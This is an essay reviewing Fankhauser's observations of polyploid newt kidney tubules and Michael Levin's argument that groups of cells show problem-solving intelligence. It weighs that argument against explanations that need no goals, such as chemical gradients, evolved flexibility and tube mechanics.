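# Fankhauser's polyploid newt kidney tubules and Michael Levin's case for intelligence in cells and machines

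## What Fankhauser found in newts with extra chromosomes

Polyploid animals have more than the usual two sets of chromosomes in each cell. In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser examined polyploid newt larvae and found that their cells were larger than normal but their kidney tubules were the normal width. Fewer cells made up the wall of each tubule, and in larvae with five sets of chromosomes a single cell sometimes bent round to form the whole ring. The biologist Michael Levin has since made the observation known well beyond embryology, because he takes it as evidence that groups of cells can reach an anatomical goal by an unfamiliar route. He uses it in a wider argument about intelligence in unusual bodies and in machines.

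Ploidy is the number of complete chromosome sets in a cell. Newt cells are normally diploid, meaning they have two sets. Haploid cells have one, triploid cells three, tetraploid cells four and pentaploid cells five. Fankhauser looked at the pronephros, the first and simplest kidney of an amphibian larva. *Functional characterization of the vertebrate primary ureter* shows its layout in the axolotl, a Mexican salamander. Blood vessels filter fluid into the body cavity, ciliated openings take the fluid up into a coiled tubule, and a long duct carries it away. The hollow space inside the tubule or duct is called the lumen.

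### Making and identifying polyploid larvae

Amphibian eggs become polyploid fairly easily. A newt egg still holds two maternal sets of chromosomes at fertilisation, and it normally expels one of them in a tiny cell, the second polar body, soon after the sperm enters. Cold at the right moment blocks the expulsion, so the egg keeps both maternal sets, the sperm adds a third, and a triploid larva develops. Schmid, Evans and Bogart (2015), in *Polyploidy in Amphibia*, give this as the probable origin of experimental triploids. They write that heat, high pressure and a prick with a fine platinum needle have also worked in amphibians. In newts and other salamanders, they report, such experiments yielded "numerous triploid and pentaploid larvae" but only a few tetraploids, and it is unclear how the pentaploids arise. From papers that Fankhauser and his co-workers published between 1939 and 1942,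 they also list triploid eastern newts and triploid and tetraploid two-lined salamanders that arose without treatment.

A polyploid larva can look normal, so the experimenter has to examine its chromosomes. Henley (1950), in *Cytological abnormalities produced by experimental temperature shock on Triturus torosus embryos*, credited Fankhauser's reports from 1938 onward with showing the value of a simple method. The experimenter clips off the larva's tail tip, fixes and stains it, and counts the chromosomes in its dividing cells. The larva survives and regrows the tip, so the experimenter can take a second sample about twelve days later.

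Chromosomes can be hard to count. The California newt has 11 in its haploid set, so a pentaploid cell should have 55. In *Heteroploidy in Triturus torosus. II*, Costello and Henley could trace only 46 in a cell they classed as pentaploid, because the rest lay too close together to follow. Some of their larvae were also mosaics, with cells of different ploidy. Mosaics made up 14 per cent of the regrown tail tips from eggs shipped across the United States on ice, compared with 0.5 per cent of those from unshipped eggs. A tail tip is therefore good evidence of the kidney's ploidy only if the larva has the same ploidy throughout. The size of the nuclei in the kidney offers a rough check, since nuclei with more DNA are larger.

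### Larger cells, fewer cells, the same tube

Each added chromosome set makes the cells larger, and the animal compensates by having fewer of them. Tetraploid salamanders have half as many cells as diploid ones, each twice the size, in organs of the same size, according to a 1999 review by Conlon and Raff quoted in BioNumbers' *Ratio between cell number in tetraploid and cell number in diploid salamander*. Held (2025), in *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster*, calls this pattern "Fankhauser's law" and writes that it appeared to hold in animals generally, except in nematode worms, where a rigid sequence of divisions produces the cells.

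A solid organ can be made of fewer, larger cells without much change in their shape. The cells of a narrow tube have to change shape, because only a handful of them form the ring around the lumen, and if each grew in proportion, the ring would widen or the wall would thicken. Fankhauser examined this case in a second 1945 paper. The cell counts cited today come from later biologists' accounts of that paper.

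According to Held, the tubule's outer diameter and wall thickness stayed the same from haploid larvae to pentaploid ones, so the lumen must have kept its width too. The cells, however, changed shape. In the essay collection *What determines cell size?* (Marshall, Young and colleagues, 2012), the developmental biologist John Wallingford describes roughly columnar cells in the normal tubule and flattened, curved ones in the pentaploid. His description is consistent with a wall of constant thickness, because a cell that is several times as wide but no taller is flat in its proportions.

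The accounts agree on this trend but give different numbers. *Origins of cellular geometry* (Marshall, 2011) gives ranges for three levels of ploidy, and Wallingford gives a single figure for each of two levels. Held redraws the cells but gives no count. Levin contrasts eight to ten cells in a cross-section of a normal newt's tubule with one in the extreme case.

| Account | Haploid | Diploid (normal) | Pentaploid |
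|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | 5–8 cells | 3–5 cells | 1–3 cells |
| Wallingford | "many" nuclei | 5 or 6 cells | 2 cells |
| Held | each cell a short arc | no count | each cell a half circle |
| Levin | no count | 8–10 cells | 1 cell |

A half circle implies two cells per ring, so Held's drawing matches Wallingford's figure, and both fall within Marshall's range. A one-cell ring is the extreme of that range, and two cells may well have been more usual. Levin's figure for the normal newt is higher than anyone else's and closer to Marshall's range for haploids than to his range for diploids.

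Some geometry helps to show which of these figures fit together. Let *C* be the circumference of the tube at the middle of its wall, *t* the thickness of the wall, *L* the length of a cell along the tube and *V* the volume of a cell. The number of cells in a cross-section is then roughly

*n* = *C* × *t* × *L* / *V*

With *C* and *t* fixed, *n* depends only on *L* and *V*. If volume rises in proportion to ploidy, a pentaploid cell has 2.5 times the volume of a diploid one, and if its length along the tube stays the same, the count should fall by a factor of 2.5. Wallingford's five or six cells become 2 to 2.4, close to the two he reports. Marshall's three to five become 1.2 to 2, within his range of one to three. Levin's eight to ten become 3.2 to 4, so to reach a single cell, the pentaploid cell would also have to shrink along the tube to between a quarter and a third of its normal length.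 On the two lower counts, then, the number of cells falls about as far as their size requires. The one-cell ring is still striking on any of these counts, because one cell encloses a lumen that several cells normally surround.

It is unclear how often a single cell closed the ring, because Marshall, Wallingford and Held don't state how many pentaploid larvae Fankhauser sectioned or how many sections showed this. Schmid and colleagues mention "numerous" pentaploids, but these came from many experiments by several groups, so the word doesn't give a sample size for the kidney. The accounts also differ over the part of the kidney involved. Marshall and Held describe the pronephric duct, while Wallingford and Levin describe tubules. Held thinks Fankhauser might have missed the change of shape without a fivefold range of chromosome sets to compare.

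Marshall compares the newts with a much older experiment in which division into cells seemed to matter even less. More than a century ago, Lillie treated the eggs of a marine worm with chemicals that stopped the cell body from dividing while the nuclei kept dividing. The result was one large cell with many nuclei. It still took on the two-lobed outline of the worm's normal swimming larva and grew tufts of cilia, and the granules inside it sorted into separate regions. By Marshall's account, this single cell came to look remarkably like a whole larva, whereas a single newt cell takes on the form of only a short stretch of tube. The worm cell's resemblance in outline does not establish that it could function as a larva.

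### What compensation does not preserve

A polyploid animal with normal size and anatomy still differs from a diploid one, because some features of the body directly follow the number or size of its cells. Bristles on the legs of fruit flies stand in straight rows, about five cells apart. Held found that triploid flies have fewer bristles and wider gaps between them. The gaps grow in proportion to the diameter of the cells. The number of cells between bristles therefore stays the same while the distance in micrometres changes, which is the reverse of what happens in the kidney tube.

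Experiments on fish and frogs have since measured the effects on the whole animal. van de Pol, Flik and Verberk (2020), in *Triploidy in zebrafish larvae*, chilled zebrafish eggs three minutes after fertilisation and obtained triploids in about 98 per cent of cases. Five days later, in a comparison of 50 pairs, the diploid larvae had on average 1.72 times as many cells as the triploids, yet the mean body length in both groups was 3.97 millimetres. The experimenters then tried to startle 73 diploid and 74 triploid larvae with ten taps, twenty seconds apart. Two diploids and 21 triploids never reacted. Among the larvae that reacted at least once, the triploids had lower average speeds at the first tap and fell further behind with later taps.

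The triploid larvae had a lower average because they increasingly failed to react. When they did react, they swam as fast as diploid larvae. Van de Pol and colleagues suspect fatigue, because large cells have less membrane for their volume and may take up oxygen too slowly to recover between bursts. But the researchers did not measure oxygen use, and their data make it hard to rule out a fault in sensing or nerve signalling, even though every larva in the speed comparison had shown that it could respond.

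Cadart, Bartz and colleagues (2023), in *Polyploidy in Xenopus lowers metabolic rate by decreasing total cell surface area*, measured oxygen consumption in triploid tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus*. They sealed each animal in a vial of water and took readings over five to seven hours. Triploid embryos at first used as much oxygen as diploids of the same mass, but from the early tadpole stage they used about 6 per cent less. The difference remained when the researchers blocked cell division with a drug, but disappeared when they used ouabain, which stops the pump that moves sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane.

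The surface area of the cells accounts for the size of the effect. At constant body mass, the number of cells falls in proportion to ploidy *P*, while the surface of each cell grows as *P* to the power 2/3. The total cell surface in the animal therefore scales as *P* to the power −1/3. Triploids have 1.5 times the diploid chromosome number, which leaves them with about 87 per cent of the diploid surface. Cadart and colleagues put the cost of running the pump at 46 per cent of the tadpole's energy budget. If only that share shrinks with the surface, the expected metabolic rate is

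0.54 + 0.46 × 0.87 ≈ 0.94

of the diploid rate, which matches the measurement. The pump may not be the whole explanation, since a drug that suppresses growth signalling also erased the difference. Still, these results point to a lower demand for energy in triploids, where the zebrafish study had proposed a weaker supply.

Nerve cells do not follow this simple geometry. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, reconstructed 26 diploid and 17 triploid neurons from the forebrains of tadpoles. The triploid neurons had about 1.5 times the volume, as expected, but their branches were nearly twice as long and slightly thinner, so their surface area increased more than their volume, by a factor of 1.65. The triploid brains had about a third fewer cells but were still slightly larger than diploid brains, so the reduction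 in cell number did not fully compensate for the larger cells. This compensation could not occur in the Mauthner cells, giant neurons that take part in escape, because tadpoles have only one pair, whether diploid or triploid.

The triploid tadpoles also differed in brain activity and behaviour. Levels of a chemical marker of nerve activity were higher throughout their brains. After a vibration, they swam faster than their diploid siblings during the first second but slower during the last minute of a two-minute recording. From the fifth to the seventh day after fertilisation, fewer of them kept swimming to the end. Their fast start makes weak muscles an unlikely cause of the later slowing. Triploid zebrafish, by contrast, reacted less often than diploids and no faster, so the effect of extra chromosomes on escape seems to depend on the species or the test.

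Fankhauser went on to study whether having fewer, larger brain cells affects learning. He, Vernon, Frank and Slack tested eastern newt larvae in *Effect of size and number of brain cells on learning in larvae* (1955). Liu and colleagues report that polyploid salamanders did worse than diploids in water mazes, both in that study and in a 1957 study of tetraploids, but they give no scores or group sizes. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, triploid tadpoles showed no such deficit. This is weak evidence against the earlier finding because the tadpoles only had to respond to seven repeated vibrations, and neither the diploids nor the triploids changed their swimming speed from one repetition to the next.

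## Levin's argument that the tubules show problem solving

Bristle spacing and brain size change when an animal's cells get larger, but the newt's kidney tubule keeps its width. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, takes this as evidence that a group of cells can solve a problem. The title, TAME for short, also names his framework for recognising and comparing minds in any material. He uses "cognition" broadly, for whatever computation goes on between perception and action, and the argument about the newts does not require cells to be conscious. Put in order, it runs as follows:

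1. A newt's kidney tubule has the same lumen whether its cells are of normal size or several times larger.
2. The enlarged cells are new to the animal, and the larva adjusts to them within its own lifetime, with no generations of selection in between.
3. The means change. In a normal larva, several cells coordinate with one another to surround the lumen. In the extreme case, one cell bends its own internal skeleton until it forms the whole ring.
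4. By a criterion that Levin takes from the psychologist William James, a system that reaches a fixed end by varying means has some intelligence.
5. The cells that build the tubule therefore solve a problem as a group, and the group has some intelligence.
6. Because the lumen stays constant while the mechanism changes, the large-scale outcome governs which molecular mechanism the cells use.

It is unclear how new the problem was to the newts. Salamanders occasionally become triploid without treatment, so selection could have acted on animals with moderately enlarged cells. The one-cell rings, however, come from pentaploids. Levin gives a clearer example of a new problem with planarians, flatworms that regrow lost parts. Barium destroys their heads, and they grow new ones that tolerate it, although they never encounter barium in the wild.

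The claim about mechanism has the least evidence. Fankhauser's sections show the shape of the cells, and Levin infers from it that the cell's skeleton did the bending. Marshall calls the mechanism "completely unexplored". Wallingford's pentaploid cells curve even when two of them share a ring, so cells seem to bend more as their number falls, well before one has to form the ring alone. That could be one mechanism acting to a greater extent rather than a switch to a different one. Cells must also still coordinate with each other, because a tube is many cells long and each ring has to join the next.

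### How the example changed from 2021 to 2025

Levin used the newts as an example before TAME, in *Life, Death, and Self* (2021). In the passage Held quotes, Levin writes that small cells coordinate to form tubules, while huge cells wrap around themselves to make tubules of the same shape and diameter. The quoted passage gives no cell counts. Levin attributes the flexibility of anatomy in general to "basal cognition", the simple kinds of information processing that existed before brains.

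In 2022 Levin added cell counts and claimed more strongly that the cell collective "creatively deploys diverse lower-level modules to solve novel problems". Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, presents the newts as a case of "top-down control". Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, mention structures made from "one giant cell" without naming newts or kidneys. They offer the case as an example of flexible problem solving, which the psychologist Nicola Clayton distinguishes from rules of thumb and learned associations, and they urge caution in applying terms from animal behaviour to what cells do. Levin's interpretation of an old observation changed, but none of these passages reports a new experiment on newts.

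His wording of James's criterion changed too. TAME presents it as a test for "minimal mentality" that mentions fixed ends and varying means, while the 2023 and 2025 papers present it as a definition of intelligence and replace "ends" with "goal". An end can simply be the state in which a process finishes. Calling it a goal suggests that something in the system works to bring it about, and whether this is true of the tubule is disputed.

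### What the argument takes from TAME

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but few people would call it intelligent for reaching the same end by different routes. Levin is less troubled by such comparisons than most, because he thinks a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics. He treats cognition as a continuum, with no line between true cognition and "just physics". He argues that evolution and embryonic development both produce minds by small steps, and that engineers can now combine living tissue and machinery in any proportion, with no obvious percentage at which cognition would begin. If he is right, cells can't be dismissed as the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent. The continuum doesn't show how intelligent they are, which Levin thinks has to be determined by experiment.

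To compare very different systems, Levin describes each as moving through a space of possible states. An animal moves through ordinary space, while a developing body moves through morphospace, the space of possible anatomical shapes. For a kidney tubule, the coordinates might be outer diameter and wall thickness. In these terms, intelligence is skill in reaching good regions of the space without getting stuck. This can require moving away from the goal at first, which a dog can do to get round a fence but a marble can't. It is unknown whether newt cells can do this, because the accounts of Fankhauser's work describe only the finished tubes, not how the cells formed them.

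Levin also ranks systems on an "axis of persuadability", according to the most efficient way to change what they do. To change a mechanical clock, a person has to understand its parts and rebuild some of them. A thermostat needs only a new setpoint, which is the state that a feedback system measures itself against and acts to restore. Animals respond to training: a trainer can teach a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about its neurons. Human beings, at the far end, can be persuaded by argument. Levin suggests that morphogenesis, the process by which cells build the shape of a body or organ, may belong at the level of the thermostat. The intelligence of the newt's cells could therefore be very modest on his own scale. He also predicts that tissues could learn from rewards and punishments, but this was still untested in 2022.

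A system's place on the axis depends partly on the observer. Levin borrows here from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it. A thermos flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but supposing that it knows which to do doesn't help anyone predict it, so Levin attributes no knowledge to it. The newts give this approach some support, because someone who assumed that the cells were working towards a normal tube would have correctly predicted the width of the pentaploid tubule. The same assumption would have failed for the brain size of triploid tadpoles and the bristle spacing of triploid flies. Without an independent way to tell which features are goals, an observer can only assign goals after seeing the result.

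### What "top-down" means

In TAME, Levin describes top-down control as a larger system changing the options open to its parts, so that each part then follows the easiest course available to it. The organ does not have to exert any extra force on its cells. He compares this to a person who locks the refrigerator in the evening and puts the keys somewhere they will be too lazy to search at midnight. In the same way, the tissue around a developing tubule might make it easiest for a small cell to fit in beside its neighbours and for a huge one to curl up.

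Levin accepts that a close enough look would show each cell obeying only physics and chemistry, so a complete mechanical account of how the cell bends would not refute him. But the bending does not confirm his view either, because a cell could also curl in response to local forces unrelated to the width of the finished tube.

*Networks of Networks*, an essay on levels of organisation in biology, draws the stronger conclusion that Fankhauser's result is one of the clearest falsifications of the idea that causes in biology must run from the bottom up. The result shows that an organ's size doesn't simply follow from the size of its cells, but it doesn't show what sets the organ's size. Molecular signals between cells are still a candidate.

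### Scrambled faces and two-headed worms

Levin discusses the newts alongside two other cases, both of which provide evidence missing from the newt case. One is the change from tadpole to frog, when the eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a tadpole with a scrambled face would become a frog with a scrambled face. Levin's group made such tadpoles, and most grew into largely normal frogs. Levin says the organs took unusual paths, sometimes went too far and came back, and stopped when they reached the right places. A fixed list of movements probably would not produce an overshoot followed by a correction. Because the researchers could follow the organs as they moved, this is stronger evidence of feedback than a finished tubule can give.

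The other case is the number of heads on a planarian. If a researcher cuts out the middle of a normal worm, the fragment grows one head and one tail. Before the cut, a fluorescent dye that responds to the voltage across cell membranes shows a depolarised region, where the voltage is reduced, at the head end. Researchers produced a second depolarised region at the tail with drugs that act on ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane. The treated worm still had one head, and its genes were active in the normal places. When the researchers cut it, the middle fragment grew two heads, although they had not altered the worm's genes. Fragments from repeated rounds of cutting in plain water also grew two heads, until another electrical treatment restored the normal number.

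In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (2022), Chris Fields and Levin report a similar change in planarians, which grew heads like those of other species after a temporary disruption of the electrical connections between their cells. The shape of their brains and the distribution of their stem cells also resembled those of the other species.

The altered voltage pattern is present in a worm that still has one head, so it can't simply be a by-product of the worm's current anatomy. Chis-Ciure and Levin use this to answer the philosopher Fred Adams, who argues that real cognition needs internal representations, which can be wrong about the world. They say the pattern represents the number of heads the worm should grow if injured. Even if "represents" is the wrong word, a single change to a physical variable had a lasting effect on how the worms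 regenerated, as one would expect if the researchers had rewritten a setpoint. The voltage pattern may still be only one link in a longer chain of causes, since researchers can also get two-headed worms by suppressing β-catenin, a protein that helps determine which end becomes the head.

Levin names no comparable variable for the newt tubule, and neither do the other biologists who discuss the case, although some describe it in similar terms. Marshall writes that it is "as though the tissue were targeted" to a particular structure. In the collection by Marshall and colleagues, Wallingford infers that some mechanism senses the size of the cells and adjusts their shape, but he doesn't identify it. If the tubule had a setpoint for width, an experimenter could alter it so that cells of normal size built a wider tube and rebuilt it at the new width after damage.

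### Defining the newt's problem

In his 2023 paper, Levin reads James's definition as a challenge to researchers to define the space in which a system operates, then state and test hypotheses about how well it can navigate that space. For the newt, the space would be the possible diameters and wall thicknesses of the tubule, and the goal would be the normal values, within some tolerance. The hypothesis would be that the tubule can return to those values after a disturbance. In TAME, Levin defines stress as a system-wide response to the distance from a setpoint, which prompts the parts to act. A tubule that was too wide should therefore produce some signal that makes its cells respond, and the signal should fade as the width returns to normal.

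Fankhauser's observation doesn't test this. The larvae were polyploid from about the time of fertilisation, long before they had kidneys, so the tubule may have had the right width from the start, leaving the cells no error to correct. The tadpoles are different because their organs began in the wrong places.

The goal is also hard to specify. When one kidney is damaged, the other often grows, and Marshall and colleagues note that larger cells then form a larger kidney of normal structure. Levin cites this kind of compensation as an example of stress recruiting other parts of the body to help. If kidneys have a target size, it must change with the demands on the organ, and a hypothesis about the newt would have to explain why larger cells don't change it.

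Chis-Ciure and Levin offer a way to put a number on problem solving. They describe a problem space as

*P* = ⟨*S*, *O*, *C*, *E*, *H*⟩

where *S* is the set of possible states, *O* the operations that lead from one state to another, *C* the constraints that rule some moves out, *E* the function that scores each state, and *H* the number of steps the system can look ahead. Each operation has a cost, in energy or time. The efficiency of the search is then

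*K* = log₁₀(*τ*_blind / *τ*_agent)

where *τ*_blind is the expected cost of reaching the goal by random moves and *τ*_agent is the expected cost for the real system. A *K* of 0 means that the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means that it is ten times more efficient.

Their simpler example is an amoeba that follows a chemical signal for a tenth of a millimetre. It takes about 100 seconds, while random wandering would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so *K* is about 2.2 to 2.3. For planarians that adapt to barium, they suppose the worm has to find the right ten genes among about 2,700 that respond to the chemical. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worms take 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

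The planarian figure depends heavily on the assumption that only one set of genes works. If a million different sets would work, *K* falls from 21 to 15. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that the measure is only as good as the random search it uses for comparison. A high score also doesn't show that the cells searched for anything, since an automatic, inherited response would beat random search by just as much. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* does not by itself measure cognition in Adams's demanding sense, but they argue that it at least gives critics a definite claim to test.

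They do not calculate *K* for the one-cell tube. That would require listing the shapes and arrangements the cells could take, the moves between them, such as dividing, sliding and bending, and the time or energy each move takes. It would also require the physical limits on those moves, a score for how far a tube departs from normal, and an estimate of how far ahead the cells' responses reach. The accounts of Fankhauser's work describe the enlarged cells and the finished tube, but not how much time or energy a polyploid larva uses to build it, so *τ*_agent is missing as well as *τ*_blind.

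## Explanations without goals, and how to test them

Nobody has identified a setpoint for the width of the newt's tubule, and biologists have three ideas that may make one unnecessary: chemical gradients that fix distances, flexibility that evolution has built into embryos, and the forces that hold a tube open. These ideas are compatible, and a full account of the tubule may well need all three.

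### Chemical gradients

In 1969 the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that embryos use positional information. The concentration of a signalling chemical, or morphogen, varies across a tissue, and each cell develops according to the concentration around it. In the simplest model, the morphogen spreads from a source while the tissue removes it at a steady rate. At a distance *x* from the source, its concentration is

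*c*(*x*) = *c*₀ e^(−*x*/λ), where λ = √(*D*/*k*)

Here *c*₀ is the concentration at the source, *D* measures how fast the morphogen spreads, and *k* measures how fast the tissue removes it. If a boundary forms where the concentration falls to a threshold *c*ₜ, its distance from the source is λ ln(*c*₀/*c*ₜ). Cell size does not appear in the formula. Held compares such a tissue to a football field, where the goalposts stay in the same place regardless of the players' build.

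Experiments on fly wings fit this picture. *Growth and size control during development* reports that changing the speed of cell division in the developing wing varied the number of cells four- to fivefold, but the adult wing was still the normal size. The wing therefore can't be stopping its growth after a set number of divisions.

Cell size could still affect a gradient indirectly if cells remove the morphogen through their surfaces. Pentaploid tissue has about 74 per cent of the cell surface of diploid tissue, by the scaling that Cadart and colleagues used for tadpoles. If the removal rate *k* falls in proportion, every boundary would move about 17 per cent further from the source. Researchers could test for this small widening by measuring polyploid tubules precisely.

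A boundary can control how much tissue goes into a kidney tubule. In *Fibronectin and Hand2 influence tubulogenesis during pronephros development and mesonephros regeneration*, Uribe-Montes, Sanabria-Camargo and colleagues (2024) studied zebrafish embryos without a working copy of *hand2*, a gene that limits the region that becomes kidney. A day after fertilisation, their tubules had more cells in cross-section and a larger lumen than normal. But the same amount of tissue could also form a narrow tube with a thick wall, so a boundary alone doesn't explain the newt tubule's width.

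### Flexibility that evolution built in

A tube of fixed width can accommodate very large cells only if the embryo's way of building tubes tolerates them. Held attributes to the biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner the view that this tolerance is built into how organs form. The argument is that no embryo has exactly the right number of cells in exactly the right places, so natural selection favours ways of building organs that work under a range of conditions. Cells that stick to their neighbours and change shape to fit the available space could then cope with sizes that selection never acted on.

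Normal kidneys do show such a range. In the zebrafish embryos, Uribe-Montes and colleagues counted seven or eight cells in a cross-section of the tubule at 18 hours and five or six at 20 hours, as the cells settled into a compact ring around a single lumen. In *Tubular cell loss in early inv/nphp2 mutant kidneys* (Shigeta, Kanazawa and Yokoyama, 2018), many tubules in healthy young mice had only two to four cells in cross-section. The two-cell rings that Wallingford describes in pentaploid newts fall within that range.

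Levin can agree with this. In *Mind Everywhere*, a philosophical defence of TAME, Levin and Resnik (2026) accept that evolutionary history explains where an ability came from, but they think biologists must also explain how cells use it in the present. A thermostat has a setpoint even though somebody built it. Evolution could likewise have produced either a set of tolerant building habits or a mechanism that measures width, and the polyploid larvae don't show which.

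### Pressure and tension

Echeverría-Alar, Narayanan Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Lumens as active balloons*, review the physics of how cavities form in tissue. Each cell first acquires polarity, a difference between the side that will face the lumen and the other sides. Proteins inside the cell establish this difference, and contact with the surrounding material helps to orient it. Junctions seal the gaps between neighbouring cells. Pumps and channels then move ions into the lumen, water follows by osmosis, and the resulting pressure pushes the wall outwards. A contractile layer beneath the cell membranes pulls against the pressure, and the lumen stops widening when the two forces balance. In a thin-walled tube of radius *r*, with an excess pressure *p* inside, the balancing tension in the wall is

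*T* = *p* × *r*

The number of cells does not appear here either. A given length of tube also has the same inner and outer surface area however many cells form it, so having fewer cells need not greatly change the pumping across the wall. It reduces only the amount of membrane between neighbouring cells.

Even a single cell can keep a tube at a steady width. *A Series of Tubes* (Buechner, Yang and Al-Hashimi, 2020) describes the excretory cell of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose hollow canals run the length of the body. The lumen is one to five micrometres across and is surrounded by a mesh of protein filaments. When the worm lacks any one of three filament proteins, large fluid-filled cysts form, sometimes almost instantly, as if pressure had burst through a restraint. Researchers have not measured this pressure directly, but it would explain the cysts well.

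A kidney tubule can also change width without a change in the number of cells around it. Shigeta and colleagues compared normal mice with mutants that develop kidney cysts because they lack part of a gene called *inv*. The mutants' tubules were wider than normal tubules with the same number of cells in cross-section. This supports a mechanical explanation in mammals, although the newt's tubule may work differently. Mechanics also doesn't explain why pressure and tension in the newt's tubule should balance at the same width when the cells are 2.5 times the normal volume.

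### What geometry explains

A simple example illustrates how much of Fankhauser's result needs a special explanation. Suppose that a diploid tubule has 5.5 cells in cross-section, the middle of Wallingford's range, that cell volume is proportional to ploidy, and that the tube's circumference and wall thickness are fixed. A pentaploid cell would have 2.5 times the volume of a diploid cell and, because it couldn't become taller, would have to cover 2.5 times as much of the wall.

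If it widens equally around and along the tube, each dimension grows by √2.5, or about 1.58, and the ring needs

5.5 / 1.58 ≈ 3.5 cells

If it widens only around the tube, the ring needs

5.5 / 2.5 = 2.2 cells

A single cell could close the ring only if it became 5.5 times as wide as a diploid cell and shrank to about 45 per cent of the normal length along the tube. The reported count of two therefore suggests that pentaploid cells stretched mostly around the tube. Unlike cross-sections, sections cut lengthwise could show this directly.

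Once the size of the tube is fixed, geometry explains why there are fewer cells. A theory of the newt tubule has to explain why the size is fixed and also why the cells stretched in a particular direction, if the lengthwise sections confirm that they did.

### A stored target or a stable outcome

A tube held open by pressure can spring back after being squeezed, even though nothing in it represents its normal width. Stability is therefore weak evidence of a goal. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) raise a broader version of this problem in *Biological agency*. They point out that animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but calling death their goal teaches us nothing. The same behaviour is usually consistent with many goals, so a biologist needs evidence beyond the outcome to choose between them. DiFrisco and Gawne think that natural selection and the feedback mechanisms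 it produces already explain what agency is meant to explain.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball objects that the original paper criticises too broad a range of views. Levin, for example, does not offer agency as a replacement for mechanism. The problem of choosing between goals remains, and Levin and Resnik answer it with a practical standard, which is that a system has a goal if the tools of control theory or behavioural science work well on it. They agree that observation alone can't establish intelligence and that researchers have to disturb the system and see what it does.

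Levin and Resnik's best evidence comes from interventions in which the experimenters control little of what the tissue does. In one experiment they cite, a 24-hour treatment led to the regrowth of a vertebrate's leg over a year and a half. The experimenters did not have to direct each cell. But a brief trigger can also start an inherited sequence of steps that runs to its end without any comparison between the result and a target. Nobody has yet used the idea of a goal to change the width of a newt's tubule, so the newt case is still open by Levin and Resnik's own standard.

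One can also accept goals in biology without placing them in the cells. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) presents a theory in which goal-directed behaviour comes from spatial fields outside the things they direct. Wolpert's gradients would be one kind of field. On this theory, the tissue around the tubule would guide its cells to a normal shape, and the cells would not need to represent that shape. Levin and Resnik welcome fields as part of the explanation but reply that cells still have to interpret them. For the newt, this means explaining how the same surroundings lead a small cell to fill part of the ring and a huge one to close it. If the cell's response to local forces is enough to explain this, calling that response "interpretation" adds little.

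### Whether a one-cell tube is new

Single-cell tubes are common in normal development, so the one-cell ring may not be a new solution, which would make Levin's argument less impressive. Buechner and colleagues list such tubes in the breathing tubes of fruit flies and in narrow blood vessels of zebrafish and mammals, including those of the kidney's filters. *C. elegans* makes three in a row, each by a different method. The pore cell wraps round and forms a junction with itself. The duct cell does the same, but then dissolves the junction and becomes seamless. In the excretory cell, small bubbles of membrane fuse to make a hollow, without any wrapping.

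These examples make it plausible that the pentaploid cell used old machinery, but they do not prove that newt kidney cells normally have the same ability. Worms and newts are only distantly related, and blood vessel cells are a different type from kidney tubule cells. Staining for junction proteins would help show which method the cell used, because a cell that had wrapped round would have a seam where it met itself, unlike a cell that had hollowed out.

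Levin and Resnik describe the newts in two ways. In a list of features associated with intelligence, they put the tubules under "diversity", meaning several ways to reach a goal. They define "novelty" separately, as using a method the agent has no experience of, and note that diverse methods need not be new. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that newt cells adapt to changes in size through "novel molecular mechanisms".

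Levin's best reply is that old mechanisms can still solve a new problem. A bird nesting on a steel beam in an airport, one of his and Resnik's examples of novelty, uses inherited nest-building skills. The question is then whether the newt cell selects a suitable method or merely responds to its size and surroundings as it always would. The curved cells of the two-cell rings suggest that it merely responds.

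### Patterns that change with cell size

In Held's triploid flies, the gaps between the leg bristles grew with the size of the cells. Held then looked for the same effect within single flies, where differences in food or temperature between animals couldn't explain it. He put fly embryos under 5,000 pounds per square inch of pressure, which disrupts the apparatus that separates chromosomes, and obtained adults with patches of tetraploid cells among diploid ones. In the tetraploid patches, the bristles were bigger and the gaps between them were wider.

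The result is easy to explain without goals. A diffusing chemical can set a distance in micrometres, while signals between touching cells can set a distance in cells. In a leg, diffusion could determine the length and cell contact could determine the spacing of the bristles. Researchers can use this account to predict which patterns will survive a change in cell size if they identify the type of signal beforehand.

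Levin can reply that any control system regulates some things and lets others vary. A thermostat holds the temperature steady while fuel use rises and falls. He and Resnik also expect an agent's goals to form a hierarchy, and the width of a kidney tube may rank higher than the spacing of bristles. In a simple narrow tube, flow at a given pressure rises with the fourth power of the radius, so a lumen 20 per cent wider would carry about twice as much fluid. But natural selection would also favour closer control of a trait with such large effects, so the reply defends Levin's view without giving it an advantage over its rivals.

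A fair comparison needs a prediction made before the result is known, and Held has proposed a suitable case. One segment of a fly's leg has a cluster of exactly five sense organs. In a fly with at least four sets of chromosomes, the cluster should still have five if development specifies the number of organs, and fewer if it specifies the area they occupy. Held has not yet been able to breed adults with enough chromosome sets throughout the body. Levin's approach would pass a real test if researchers could use it to determine in advance whether the goal was number or area.

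### Consciousness and the goals of tissues

Held also claims that Levin attributes the newt cells' adaptability to a primitive level of consciousness, which misdescribes Levin's argument about newts. The passage Held quotes in support mentions "basal cognition" and "anatomical goals", but not consciousness. In TAME, Levin writes that most of his discussion concerns cognitive function and leaves aside what it is like to have an experience. *Collective intelligence*, a later paper that Levin co-wrote, makes no claims about the first-person experience of groups of cells.

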